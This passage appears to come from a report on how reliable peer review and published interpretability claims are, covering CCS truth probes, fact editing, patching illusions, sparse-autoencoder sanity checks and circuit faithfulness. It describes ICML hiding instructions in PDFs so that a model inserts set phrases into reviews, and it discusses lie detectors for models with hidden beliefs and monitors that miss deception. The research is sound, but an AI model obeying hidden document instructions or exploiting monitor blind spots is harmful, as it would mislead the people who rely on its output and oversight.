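Another approach is to look for mistakes in published papers. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR. One model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second removed those it classified as false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. At NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

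Most of the mistakes were minor, but 23.8% of papers at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at TMLR had at least one mistake that might change a result or its interpretation.

The checker also makes mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of its flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in papers by members of the team, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held across the whole sample, papers would average about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or 6.5, real mistakes each. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

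The checker was less accurate at judging severity. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it classed 76 as substantive and the human checkers classed 86, but both classed only 62 of the same mistakes as substantive. The percentages for substantive mistakes are therefore less certain than the finding that small mistakes are common.

Reviewers didn't necessarily miss every error in these counts. Some will have noticed a wrong subscript and not thought it worth mentioning, and other mistakes were probably in appendices that reviewers didn't have to read. Bianchi and colleagues also didn't compare the accepted papers with rejected ones or with earlier drafts, so the counts can't show how many errors review had already removed.

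They also told the checker to ignore experimental design. It looked for contradictions between a paper's claims and its results, so it might have flagged the crudest overclaims. But a paper could report every number correctly, call a direction "the model's deception mechanism" based on a probe, and not be flagged. The checker also read only the papers, so it could not catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the code.

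### The ICML trial of rules on AI use

The rules for reviewing might be part of the reason reviewers miss so much. In 2026, ICML tested two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned it entirely, while the permissive policy let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Authors had allowed the permissive policy for 16,877 papers. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these to the conservative policy and compared them with the rest. They also randomly assigned policies to 1,920 reviewers willing to work under either, so Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper.

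Decisions were nearly identical under the two policies. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the conservative policy and 26.5% of those left under the permissive one, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. In the within-paper comparison, average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 either way. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

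Many reviewers admitted breaking the rules in an anonymous survey after the review process ended. Under the conservative policy, 22.5% said they had used a language model despite the ban. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly banned, such as drafting part of the review. Another 40.7% had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. The true rates may differ because award-winning reviewers were overrepresented among the 1,486 respondents.

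To catch reviewers who used language models against the rules, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs that made a model insert two chosen phrases into any review it wrote. The phrases appeared in only about 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy. This method caught only reviewers who uploaded the file and pasted back the output, so we would expect a low figure even if the survey is right.

Because some reviewers broke the rules, the trial measures the effect of the rules and not of AI use itself. Kim and colleagues point out that the rules did change behaviour. Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative policy, compared with 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive one. But because this gap is only 13 percentage points, a moderate effect of AI use on individual reviewers could have been too diluted to show up in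 the scores.

The trial also doesn't show whether either group was more accurate, because nobody knew which papers had errors. The only measure of quality was area chairs' ratings of the reviews. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were rated 0.08 higher on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but the comparison within papers showed no difference. Length can inflate such ratings. In a 2022 experiment described in the NeurIPS slides, Shah and colleagues made reviews longer by repeating content without adding information. Other researchers rated the longer versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, against 3.73 for the originals. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the 0.08 difference in the ICML trial fell by half.

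Reviewers banned from using AI and reviewers allowed to use it could therefore reach the same decisions either because both groups catch errors well or because both miss the same ones. An overclaim that neither the reviewer nor the model recognises would be missed under either rule.

### What acceptance tells a reader

How much acceptance should change someone's belief in a claim depends on how much more often a conference accepts sound claims than unsound ones. Nobody has measured those rates for mechanistic claims, so the following calculation is illustrative.

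Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being sound. The conference accepts 35% of papers whose main claim is sound and 20% of those whose main claim is unsound. Bayes' rule gives:

P(sound | accepted) = P(accepted | sound) × P(sound) / [P(accepted | sound) × P(sound) + P(accepted | unsound) × P(unsound)]

= 0.35 × 0.5 / (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 64%

So acceptance raises the reader's confidence that a paper is sound from 50% to 64%. If half of its submissions were sound, this conference would accept 27.5% overall, close to ICML's actual 26.6% in 2026. But a real acceptance rate can't show the split between sound and unsound papers, which is what matters here.

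Suppose the claim also passes another team's test, which 80% of sound claims and 10% of unsound claims pass. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 1, where odds are the probability that the claim is sound divided by the probability that it isn't. Acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.35/0.20 = 1.75, and passing the test multiplies them by 0.80/0.10 = 8. The odds are then 14 to 1, a probability of about 93% that the claim is sound.

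The result also depends on how likely the claim seemed at the outset. A striking claim about deception in all language models might start with only a 20% chance of being true. Acceptance would then raise that to 30%, and passing the test would raise it to 78%.

The assumed advantage for sound claims may also be too large. If reviewers rarely notice a certain kind of overclaim, they will accept sound and unsound papers at nearly the same rate, and acceptance will be almost no evidence that a claim is sound. Acceptance could even be evidence against a claim, because overclaiming makes a finding look more significant. If reviewers missed the overclaim and accepted 35% of the unsound papers but only 30% of the sound ones, acceptance would lower a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 46%.

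Multiplying 1.75 by 8 also assumes that unsound claims that reviewers accepted are no more likely to pass the test than other unsound claims. They will be more likely to pass if the reviewers and the testers share blind spots. If q is the share of accepted unsound claims that pass the test, and sound claims still pass 80% of the time, the final odds are 1.75 × 0.80/q.

| Accepted unsound claims that pass the test (q) | Reader's final belief |
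| --- | --- |
| 10% (no shared blind spots) | 93% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 30% | 82% |
| 50% (complete overlap) | 74% |

With these numbers, q can't exceed 50%. The reviewers accept 20% of unsound claims and the test passes 10%, so even if the reviewers accepted every unsound claim that passes, those would be half of the unsound claims they accepted. At that limit, the test still passes only 10% of unsound claims overall, but a pass raises the reader's belief from 64% to 74% instead of 93%.

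Shared blind spots seem likely when the second check resembles the first. A team that repeats the deception study with the original prompts could confuse lying with being told to lie, as the authors and reviewers did. A team that writes its own prompts is more likely to notice the problem, even if its test is otherwise less strict. In the same illustration, a reader would be 88% confident that a claim is sound after an independent test that lets through 20% of unsound claims, but only 74% confident after a test that lets through half as many and fully shares the reviewers' blind spots.

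## Published claims that later work weakened or corrected

Testing a published claim again can add a lot of evidence beyond the paper's acceptance, provided the new test doesn't repeat the reviewers' mistakes. Researchers have run such tests on several well-known interpretability claims. Four of these cases show which faults a reviewer could have found by reading the paper and which could only be found with a new experiment.

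### Finding what a model knows without labels

Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. They can't label answers to questions that nobody can answer yet, and the probe may learn what people believe instead of what the model represents as true. To avoid these problems, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster for its 2023 conference.

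CCS turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" statement and the average "no" activation from every "no" statement, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a probe p, which gives each statement a probability of being true, to make this quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

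L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. The formula does not use the right answers. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this consistent structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues called their results an initial step and noted that they hadn't tested CCS on models that lie.

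A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula doesn't single out truth. Their proof works for any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h = 1 if the question has the property and h = 0 if it doesn't. For a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that only checks whether the number of letters is even therefore has the lowest possible loss. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, some probe with the same loss sorts them that way.

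The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A simple probe might be unable to count letters, for example. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many probes predicted the added word perfectly. Both statements in a pair end in the same word, so a low-loss probe of this kind has to respond to the combination of the word and the answer.

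In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence about whether a character named Alice thought the film review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and right answers about everything else. Nearly half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies. Farquhar and colleagues don't conclude that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film-review test, a probe that only checked whether two mentions of "positive" or "negative" matched would have produced the same result.

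Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found that CCS failed on another model, LLaMA 30B, when tested on plain sentences and their negations. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, although the loss was very low. At one layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation, which the subtraction step was supposed to prevent.

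That result counts more against the general claim than against the original numbers. CCS had scored only 61.7% on GPT-J, the one model in the original study with LLaMA's type of architecture. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better correction step might exist. They also found that training on labelled data did not solve the problem. Their probes, trained on labelled statements about other subjects, scored about 82% on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% on negated versions of such facts.

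Two weaknesses were visible in the original paper. Its table includes a method based on principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. This method scored 70.1% without the consistency formula, so the formula seems to have added about one percentage point. Burns and colleagues also had to decide whether a high output meant "true" or "false", and they chose whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. With 400 test questions, this choice would raise the accuracy of pure guessing only to about 52% on average, but it uses the right answers, which the method was meant to do without.

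The evidence on misleading prompts was thin too. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping to make the models answer wrongly. This had a large effect on only one model, UnifiedQA, whose accuracy when answering directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at 82% to 84%. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without misleading it. The abstract includes the result without this caveat. Burns and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers for feedback, so review may have prompted some of these disclosures, but the claim that few other features would fit the formula remained after review.

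They also state that they balanced the labels, so that each answer was correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* later showed that CCS can fail without this step, which looks routine but requires knowing the answers.

Burns defended the broader idea by arguing that even if several features look like truth, there may be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many different people and groups would help a model predict internet text.

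Work on CCS has continued. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote it as a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution and got similar accuracy. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, in a paper published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, used a modified version to study how models represent harmful and safe statements. Their abstract describes CCS as one of the probes that "reveal latent beliefs", the claim Farquhar and colleagues had disputed. But Sadiekh and colleagues treat its reliability for judging alignment as an open question.

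The wider goal of reading a model's beliefs looks difficult but not hopeless. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives some evidence for it. Researchers trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, and probes could often still recover the right answers.

More recently, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

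von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, returned to something close to the Alice problem. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tried eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

### Locating facts in order to edit them

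In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (NeurIPS 2022), Meng and colleagues made a claim about where language models store facts, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They scrambled the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" so that the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored internal values from the normal run, a few at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. The important values were concentrated in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

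To confirm this, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, an editing method that changes a layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Rome". They tried it at different layers and tokens, and edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. They took the match as evidence that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

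Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match held for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer with a strong tracing effect for that fact should work well. They first predicted the success of each edit from the choice of layer alone. Adding the tracing effect as a second predictor raised R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains, by at most 0.03. They also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing more and more closely. In one version, the edit had to make the model give the answer it had produced when the subject was scrambled. Tracing still predicted success very weakly.

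Both findings can be true, because the layers identified by tracing and the best layers to edit can match on average but differ for individual facts. Suppose tracing points to layer 12 for half of the facts and layer 20 for the other half, while edits work best at layer 16 for all of them. The average is layer 16 in both cases, but tracing doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit for any particular fact.

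Hase and colleagues' result undermines the use of successful edits to confirm where a fact is stored. It doesn't show that tracing is wrong about storage, because an edit might override a fact from a different place. ROME remains useful as what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, even if the explanation of why it works is incomplete.

A careful reader of the original paper could have noticed that a successful edit doesn't prove the fact was stored where the edit was made, but couldn't have known that the match would disappear for individual facts. Another team ran that analysis and posted it 11 months after the original preprint, soon after Meng and colleagues had presented their work at the conference.

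### Patching part of an activation

Researchers often patch only part of an activation, such as a single direction, to find out which part carries a feature. If the output then changes as predicted, they may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model represents the feature along that direction. The hypothetical group with the "deception direction" might reason this way after its patches change the number of lies the model tells.

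*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed how this inference can fail. The direction may combine two parts, neither of which the model normally uses for the feature. One part is disconnected, so it varies with the feature but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs.

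A small invented network with three internal numbers shows the arithmetic. Its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the real signal.

| | First | Second | Third | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B after patching one direction from A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

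The patch in the last row uses the direction s = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two numbers equally. The rule for patching along s is:

patched B = B + [s · (A − B)] s

Here A − B = (2, 0, 2), so s · (A − B) = √2, and the patch adds (1, 1, 0) to B. This changes the output from −1 to 1, the output for A, even though the third number hasn't changed. Patching only the first number has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching only the second has no effect because it is 0 for both inputs. The combined patch uses the difference in the first number to set the second to 1, a value it never takes in normal use.

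Patching a larger subspace (several directions at once) doesn't solve the problem. Makelov and colleagues show that a misleading pair of directions can be combined with others that barely vary with the feature, and the resulting subspace has the same fault. They expect weakly active directions to be common in real networks, which have thousands of dimensions. They also link the illusion to fact editing, where changing a layer can alter the answer even if the layer didn't store the original fact. This could explain what Hase and colleagues had found.

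Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop methods for finding such subspaces, replied in January 2024, two months after the preprint. They argued that the paper defined illusions too broadly, so that some sensible explanations would count as illusions. They also attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. But they credited the paper with advancing the field.

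The arithmetic is undisputed, so a successful patch alone can't show that a direction carries the feature in normal use. It is less clear how often patches succeed in practice along directions that don't. Lin and Liu assume that this doesn't happen.

Before this work, reviewers would have had little reason to ask about dormant directions. Now they can at least check whether a paper tests the parts of a patched direction separately. Finding out whether a given direction has the fault still requires measurements inside the network.

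### How small networks learn group operations

The last case concerns networks small enough to study completely. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called S5. Researchers train a small network to take two of these reorderings, a and b, and output the single reordering, ab, that has the same effect as both together.

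Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, presented at ICML 2023, proposed a general algorithm by which networks could do this for any finite group. It represents each operation g by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network then scores each possible answer c by the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal:

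score(c) = trace[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹]

If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Chughtai and colleagues proved that the algorithm gives correct answers and presented evidence that trained networks use it. They wanted to know to what extent different networks learn the same solution.

Ten months later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) offered a different account of networks trained on S5 and on S6, the 720 ways of reordering six objects. In this account, the network works with cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is all the reorderings that send a given object to a given place. If b moves object 1 to place 3, and a moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then the answer must move object 1 to place 5. Doing this for every object leaves only one possible answer. Stander and colleagues warn that more than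 one theory can fit the same observations, particularly if those cover only some of the possible inputs.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then compared the explanations by trying to turn each into a proof. Running an S5 network on all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of inputs establishes its accuracy exactly, but doesn't explain how it works. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation. With an incomplete explanation, the guaranteed minimum will be lower or the proof will need more computation.

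Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argue that the earlier explanations don't fully account for how the networks behave. Their own explanation gave shorter proofs and better guarantees, but they had to translate the earlier explanations into proofs themselves, and a better translation might exist. They present their explanation as a step towards unifying the two earlier accounts, so the earlier work seems to have been incomplete rather than simply wrong.

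This kind of check is stricter than testing an explanation with a few experiments, because a guarantee has to cover every input. But the tasks checked this way are tiny, and nobody could list every possible prompt to a language model. The current account of a network that does one well-defined calculation took 20 months and three papers to reach. A claim about how a large model deceives people will probably be much harder to settle.

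### Faults on the page and faults that needed a test

| Case | What a careful reader could have seen | What took a new test or analysis | Time to the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth without labels | Other properties fit the formula, and a simpler method does almost as well | Probes follow added words, negations or Alice's opinion | 7 and 12 months |
| Fact editing | A successful edit doesn't prove where the fact was stored | Tracing barely predicts success for individual facts | 11 months |
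| Subspace patching | The parts of the direction lack separate tests (a check that few would have known to ask for before 2023) | Whether the direction combines a disconnected part and a dormant one | No single starting date |
| Group operations | A proof that an algorithm works doesn't prove that the network runs it | Whether another account explains more of the behaviour | 10 and 20 months |

The times run from the first preprint of the claim to the preprint of each test.

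In most of these cases, a reader could have seen that the conclusion went beyond the evidence, but could not have told whether it was false. Reviewers can catch an overclaim without knowing whether the claim is false. Without running any code, a reviewer of the CCS paper could have asked Burns and colleagues to drop the sentence about "few other features". A reviewer of the fact-editing paper could have asked for a more cautious statement about storage.

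These faults are easier to spot in hindsight, but specialists noticed some of the ones in the CCS paper early on. Farquhar and colleagues cite a post by Huben from December 2022, the month of the preprint, which suggested that a model might contain many truth-like features because it can play many roles. They also cite a May 2023 post by Emmons, which used Burns and colleagues' published results to argue that the consistency formula contributed little. Huben and Emmons chose this paper because it interested them, whereas a conference reviewer has to get through a whole batch of papers.

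A few faults can be found only in the code. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned and undated list, includes a missing step in the probe and a failure to separate training and test data before normalising them. The list covers a public repository and a separate archive, and some of the bugs are in the repository, so they may not have affected the published numbers.

### Can the literature be left to correct itself?

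Several of the corrections appeared at the same conferences as the original claims. NeurIPS published Hase and colleagues' paper a year after the paper it tested. ICML accepted the coset account in 2024, a year after it accepted the first account of group operations. ICLR published both the work on patching illusions and the later comparison by proofs. Conference reviewers were evidently willing to accept work that challenged established results. This is a good reason to trust a claim more once it has been public for several years and other teams have tried hard to refute it.

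Later correction is a weaker reason to trust a new paper. Where the table gives a time, the first published test came 7 to 11 months after the claim, and the group-operations question took almost twice as long to reach its latest account. A company that relied on one of these claims in the meantime would have made its decision before the test appeared. Blog posts were faster. Huben's reservations about CCS were online months before the conference, but a reader who looked only at the list of accepted papers wouldn't have known about them.

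Corrections can also fail to reach the people who need them. ICLR's page for the paper by Burns and colleagues carries the original abstract, and a later team can cite the method for what was first claimed. A correction may also be disputed, as in the exchange between Makelov and colleagues and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. An official who had hoped to rely on peer review would then have to judge a technical argument between specialists.

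The teams here could run their tests because they had models whose activations they could read, or networks small enough for them to train. Outsiders usually can't do the same with a company's unreleased model, so a claim about such a model may go unchallenged simply because nobody else can examine it.

### Why four cases don't give an error rate

These cases are well known because someone found a problem, so we can't use them to estimate what share of accepted interpretability papers overclaim. Adding the disputes about sparse autoencoders and circuit scores wouldn't change that.

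The number of corrections doesn't show how many published papers are unsound, because it also depends on how many have been properly tested. Suppose a conference has accepted 500 interpretability papers. If 2% are unsound and other teams have properly tested 40% of all the papers, we would expect 500 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 4 corrections. We would also expect four if 40% were unsound and other teams had tested only 2%, which would be a much more serious problem.

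The comparison is harder still because striking claims attract more tests, so their faults are more likely to be found. They may also be more likely to be overstated. Modest papers, such as those about monitoring probes, might be sounder on average, but their faults could easily go unnoticed until a developer relies on the work. To estimate the error rate, researchers would have to test a random sample of accepted claims, including those nobody has questioned.

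## Tests of the methods on random networks and repeated runs

Checking accepted claims one at a time is slow, but many interpretability papers share a few methods that researchers can test directly. If a method gives good scores where there is nothing to find, or different answers on each run, every paper that relies on it shares that weakness. Many of these tests concern sparse autoencoders.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

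A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network. It expands a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from the nonzero entries. Each entry in the long list is a candidate feature. There are often tens of thousands of candidates, too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model read the text that activates a feature most strongly and write a short explanation, such as "names of bridges". They then score the explanation automatically.

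Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a null control on this procedure. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on three versions that had random weights:

- all the weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
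- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the network)
- the model as it was before any training

The researchers also fed the trained model new random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the model received different numbers each time the word "bridge" appeared. Nobody should be able to explain features found in that version.

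For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 explain them, and scored the explanations with a test called fuzzing. In this test, the language model receives passages with some tokens marked and has to predict, using only the explanation, whether those tokens activated the feature.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the randomised networks overlapped, and only the version with scrambled inputs scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on a one-layer transformer and on models of chess games also found clearer differences. A paper therefore can't use another paper's null control in place of its own.

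Suppose the group with the "deception direction" had instead used an autoencoder and found a feature that a language model explains as "deception", with an AUC of 0.85. If features from a randomised copy of the network score 0.83 on average, the 0.85 shows that the explanation fits the feature, but it is hardly any evidence that the network learned a concept of deception, since the feature might fire on the word "lie".

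It may seem odd that a random network has readable features at all. Part of the reason is probably that it still receives readable text. Let z be a long list of concepts, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and let the matrix D squeeze them into a shorter list x, with some noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z + Wε. This has the same form as x = Dz + ε, with WD in place of D, so an autoencoder may still recover z. Real layers also do more than multiply. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may both preserve the existing structure of their inputs and make them sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

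They found a difference that did not show up in the standard scores. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation spreads over tokens, using the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise like this. So autoencoders probably find something in trained networks that random ones lack, but a high average score for explanations doesn't show this difference.

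Heap and colleagues originally called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title is about the metrics they tested. They used one family of models, one source of text and one model to write the explanations, so the metrics might distinguish trained from random networks better with other combinations.

The same check had exposed a problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and found that some popular methods still produced maps similar to the originals. A method can draw a convincing map by tracing the outline of a bird, without using anything the classifier has learned.

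Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values nearly matched fully trained ones. If a paper's only evidence for its features is a score that a partly random autoencoder can nearly match, the score shows little benefit from full training.

### Training the autoencoder again

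An autoencoder starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the features it finds are the model's own concepts, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text with different seeds. In one case, an autoencoder for a layer of Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 features, but only 30% were shared across seeds, so a second run would not have found roughly 92,000 of them.

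Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in three language models, two datasets and several autoencoder designs. An older design was more stable than TopK, a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active for each token. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

Later work makes the instability look less serious. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

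Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features can reflect a structure that reproduces across runs. For example, suppose a network uses a plane, and one autoencoder describes it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each feature from the first run has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.71 with each feature from the second, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A researcher who required 0.8 for a match would count no shared features, even though both runs found the same plane.

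A developer building a monitor might therefore do better to watch a group of related features than a single one. The developer would also want to know whether the particular feature in the safety case recurs across training runs, because an average over 131,000 features is weak evidence about any one of them. Researchers can test this with little extra compute by training a few more autoencoders and looking for the feature in each, then report the result in their paper.

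A feature that recurs across training runs isn't necessarily meaningful. An autoencoder trained on a random network could plausibly find a feature for a common word in every run. Good performance doesn't guarantee that features recur, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A paper needs both the null control and the seed test because they catch different faults.

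Researchers can repeat a circuit analysis in much the same way, by drawing a new sample of prompts and searching for the circuit again. Retraining the language model is a harder test. Trott did this with small models and found that even simple attention heads formed in different layers. A company can't cheaply retrain a large model several times, but it doesn't need to if its claim is only about the model it plans to release.

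### When several explanations fit

A method could pass all these tests and still support more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an ICLR paper, treats this as a problem of the statistical concept of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated standard of validity. The paper tested for identifiability in trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network, by looking for every explanation that met strict causal criteria.

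The search found many different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. There were also several valid interpretations of what each circuit computed, so neither the location of the computation nor the algorithm was unique.

A made-up network shows how both can happen. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It adds the inputs to get a number h, then outputs 1 if h = 1.

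One researcher says that the network counts the ones and checks whether the count is exactly one. Another says that h encodes two facts, whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and that the network answers 1 if only the first is true. To decide between these explanations, they patch h = 2 from the inputs (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0). The answer changes from 1 to 0, as both predicted. No patch of h can distinguish the two explanations, because h can only be 0, 1 or 2 and both explanations imply the same answer for each value.

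If the network had a second copy of h, and the last step worked with either copy intact, two different circuits would each reproduce every answer, one with only the first copy and one with only the second. Someone who found one of them and stopped looking could easily call it "the mechanism".

Researchers testing a language model can try only some inputs and interventions, so two accounts that agree on those may still make different predictions elsewhere, for instance after more training. If the accounts made the same predictions for every input and every intervention, a developer could use either. The duplicate circuit matters more directly, because a monitor that reads only the first copy would miss a deception that runs through the second.

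It is unclear how far this applies to large models. A language model does far more than a small MLP, which might rule out some rival explanations, but it also has vastly more components that could be used to construct them. The two accounts of group multiplication discussed earlier show that specialists can disagree about an algorithm even in a network they can study completely. A reviewer who reads that a circuit is faithful should ask whether the researchers searched for other equally faithful circuits. If they didn't, "a circuit that can perform the task" is a safer description than "the circuit".

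### How the score depends on what replaces the rest

The same circuit can get quite different faithfulness scores depending on how researchers ablate, or switch off, the rest of the network. They can set a component's activations to zero, replace them with their average over many prompts, or copy them from a different prompt.

For example, if a model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 4 points, the faithfulness of a circuit in that model is the preference that remains after ablation, divided by 4.

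| What replaces the rest of the network | Remaining preference | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 1.0 | 25% |
| Averages over similar prompts | 3.4 | 85% |
| Values from a different prompt | 2.6 | 65% |

Replacing the components outside a circuit with zeros may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the circuit might fail only for that reason. Replacing them with averages can instead make the circuit look better than it is. If every prompt in the sample is a question about a city, the averages still carry the information that the answer is a city, and the circuit gets credit for work that other components did. Even when a paper correctly reports a score of 85%, a reader needs to know which ablation produced it and, ideally, what scores the others produced.

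A common score for autoencoders has a similar problem, because it depends on the ablation used for comparison. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version and measure how much the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) rises. They compare this with the rise when they replace the activations with zeros. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 2.5 with the autoencoder and to 12 with zeros. The rise with the autoencoder is 5% of the rise with zeros, so the autoencoder "recovers" 95% of the loss. If a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 4, the same autoencoder would recover 75%.

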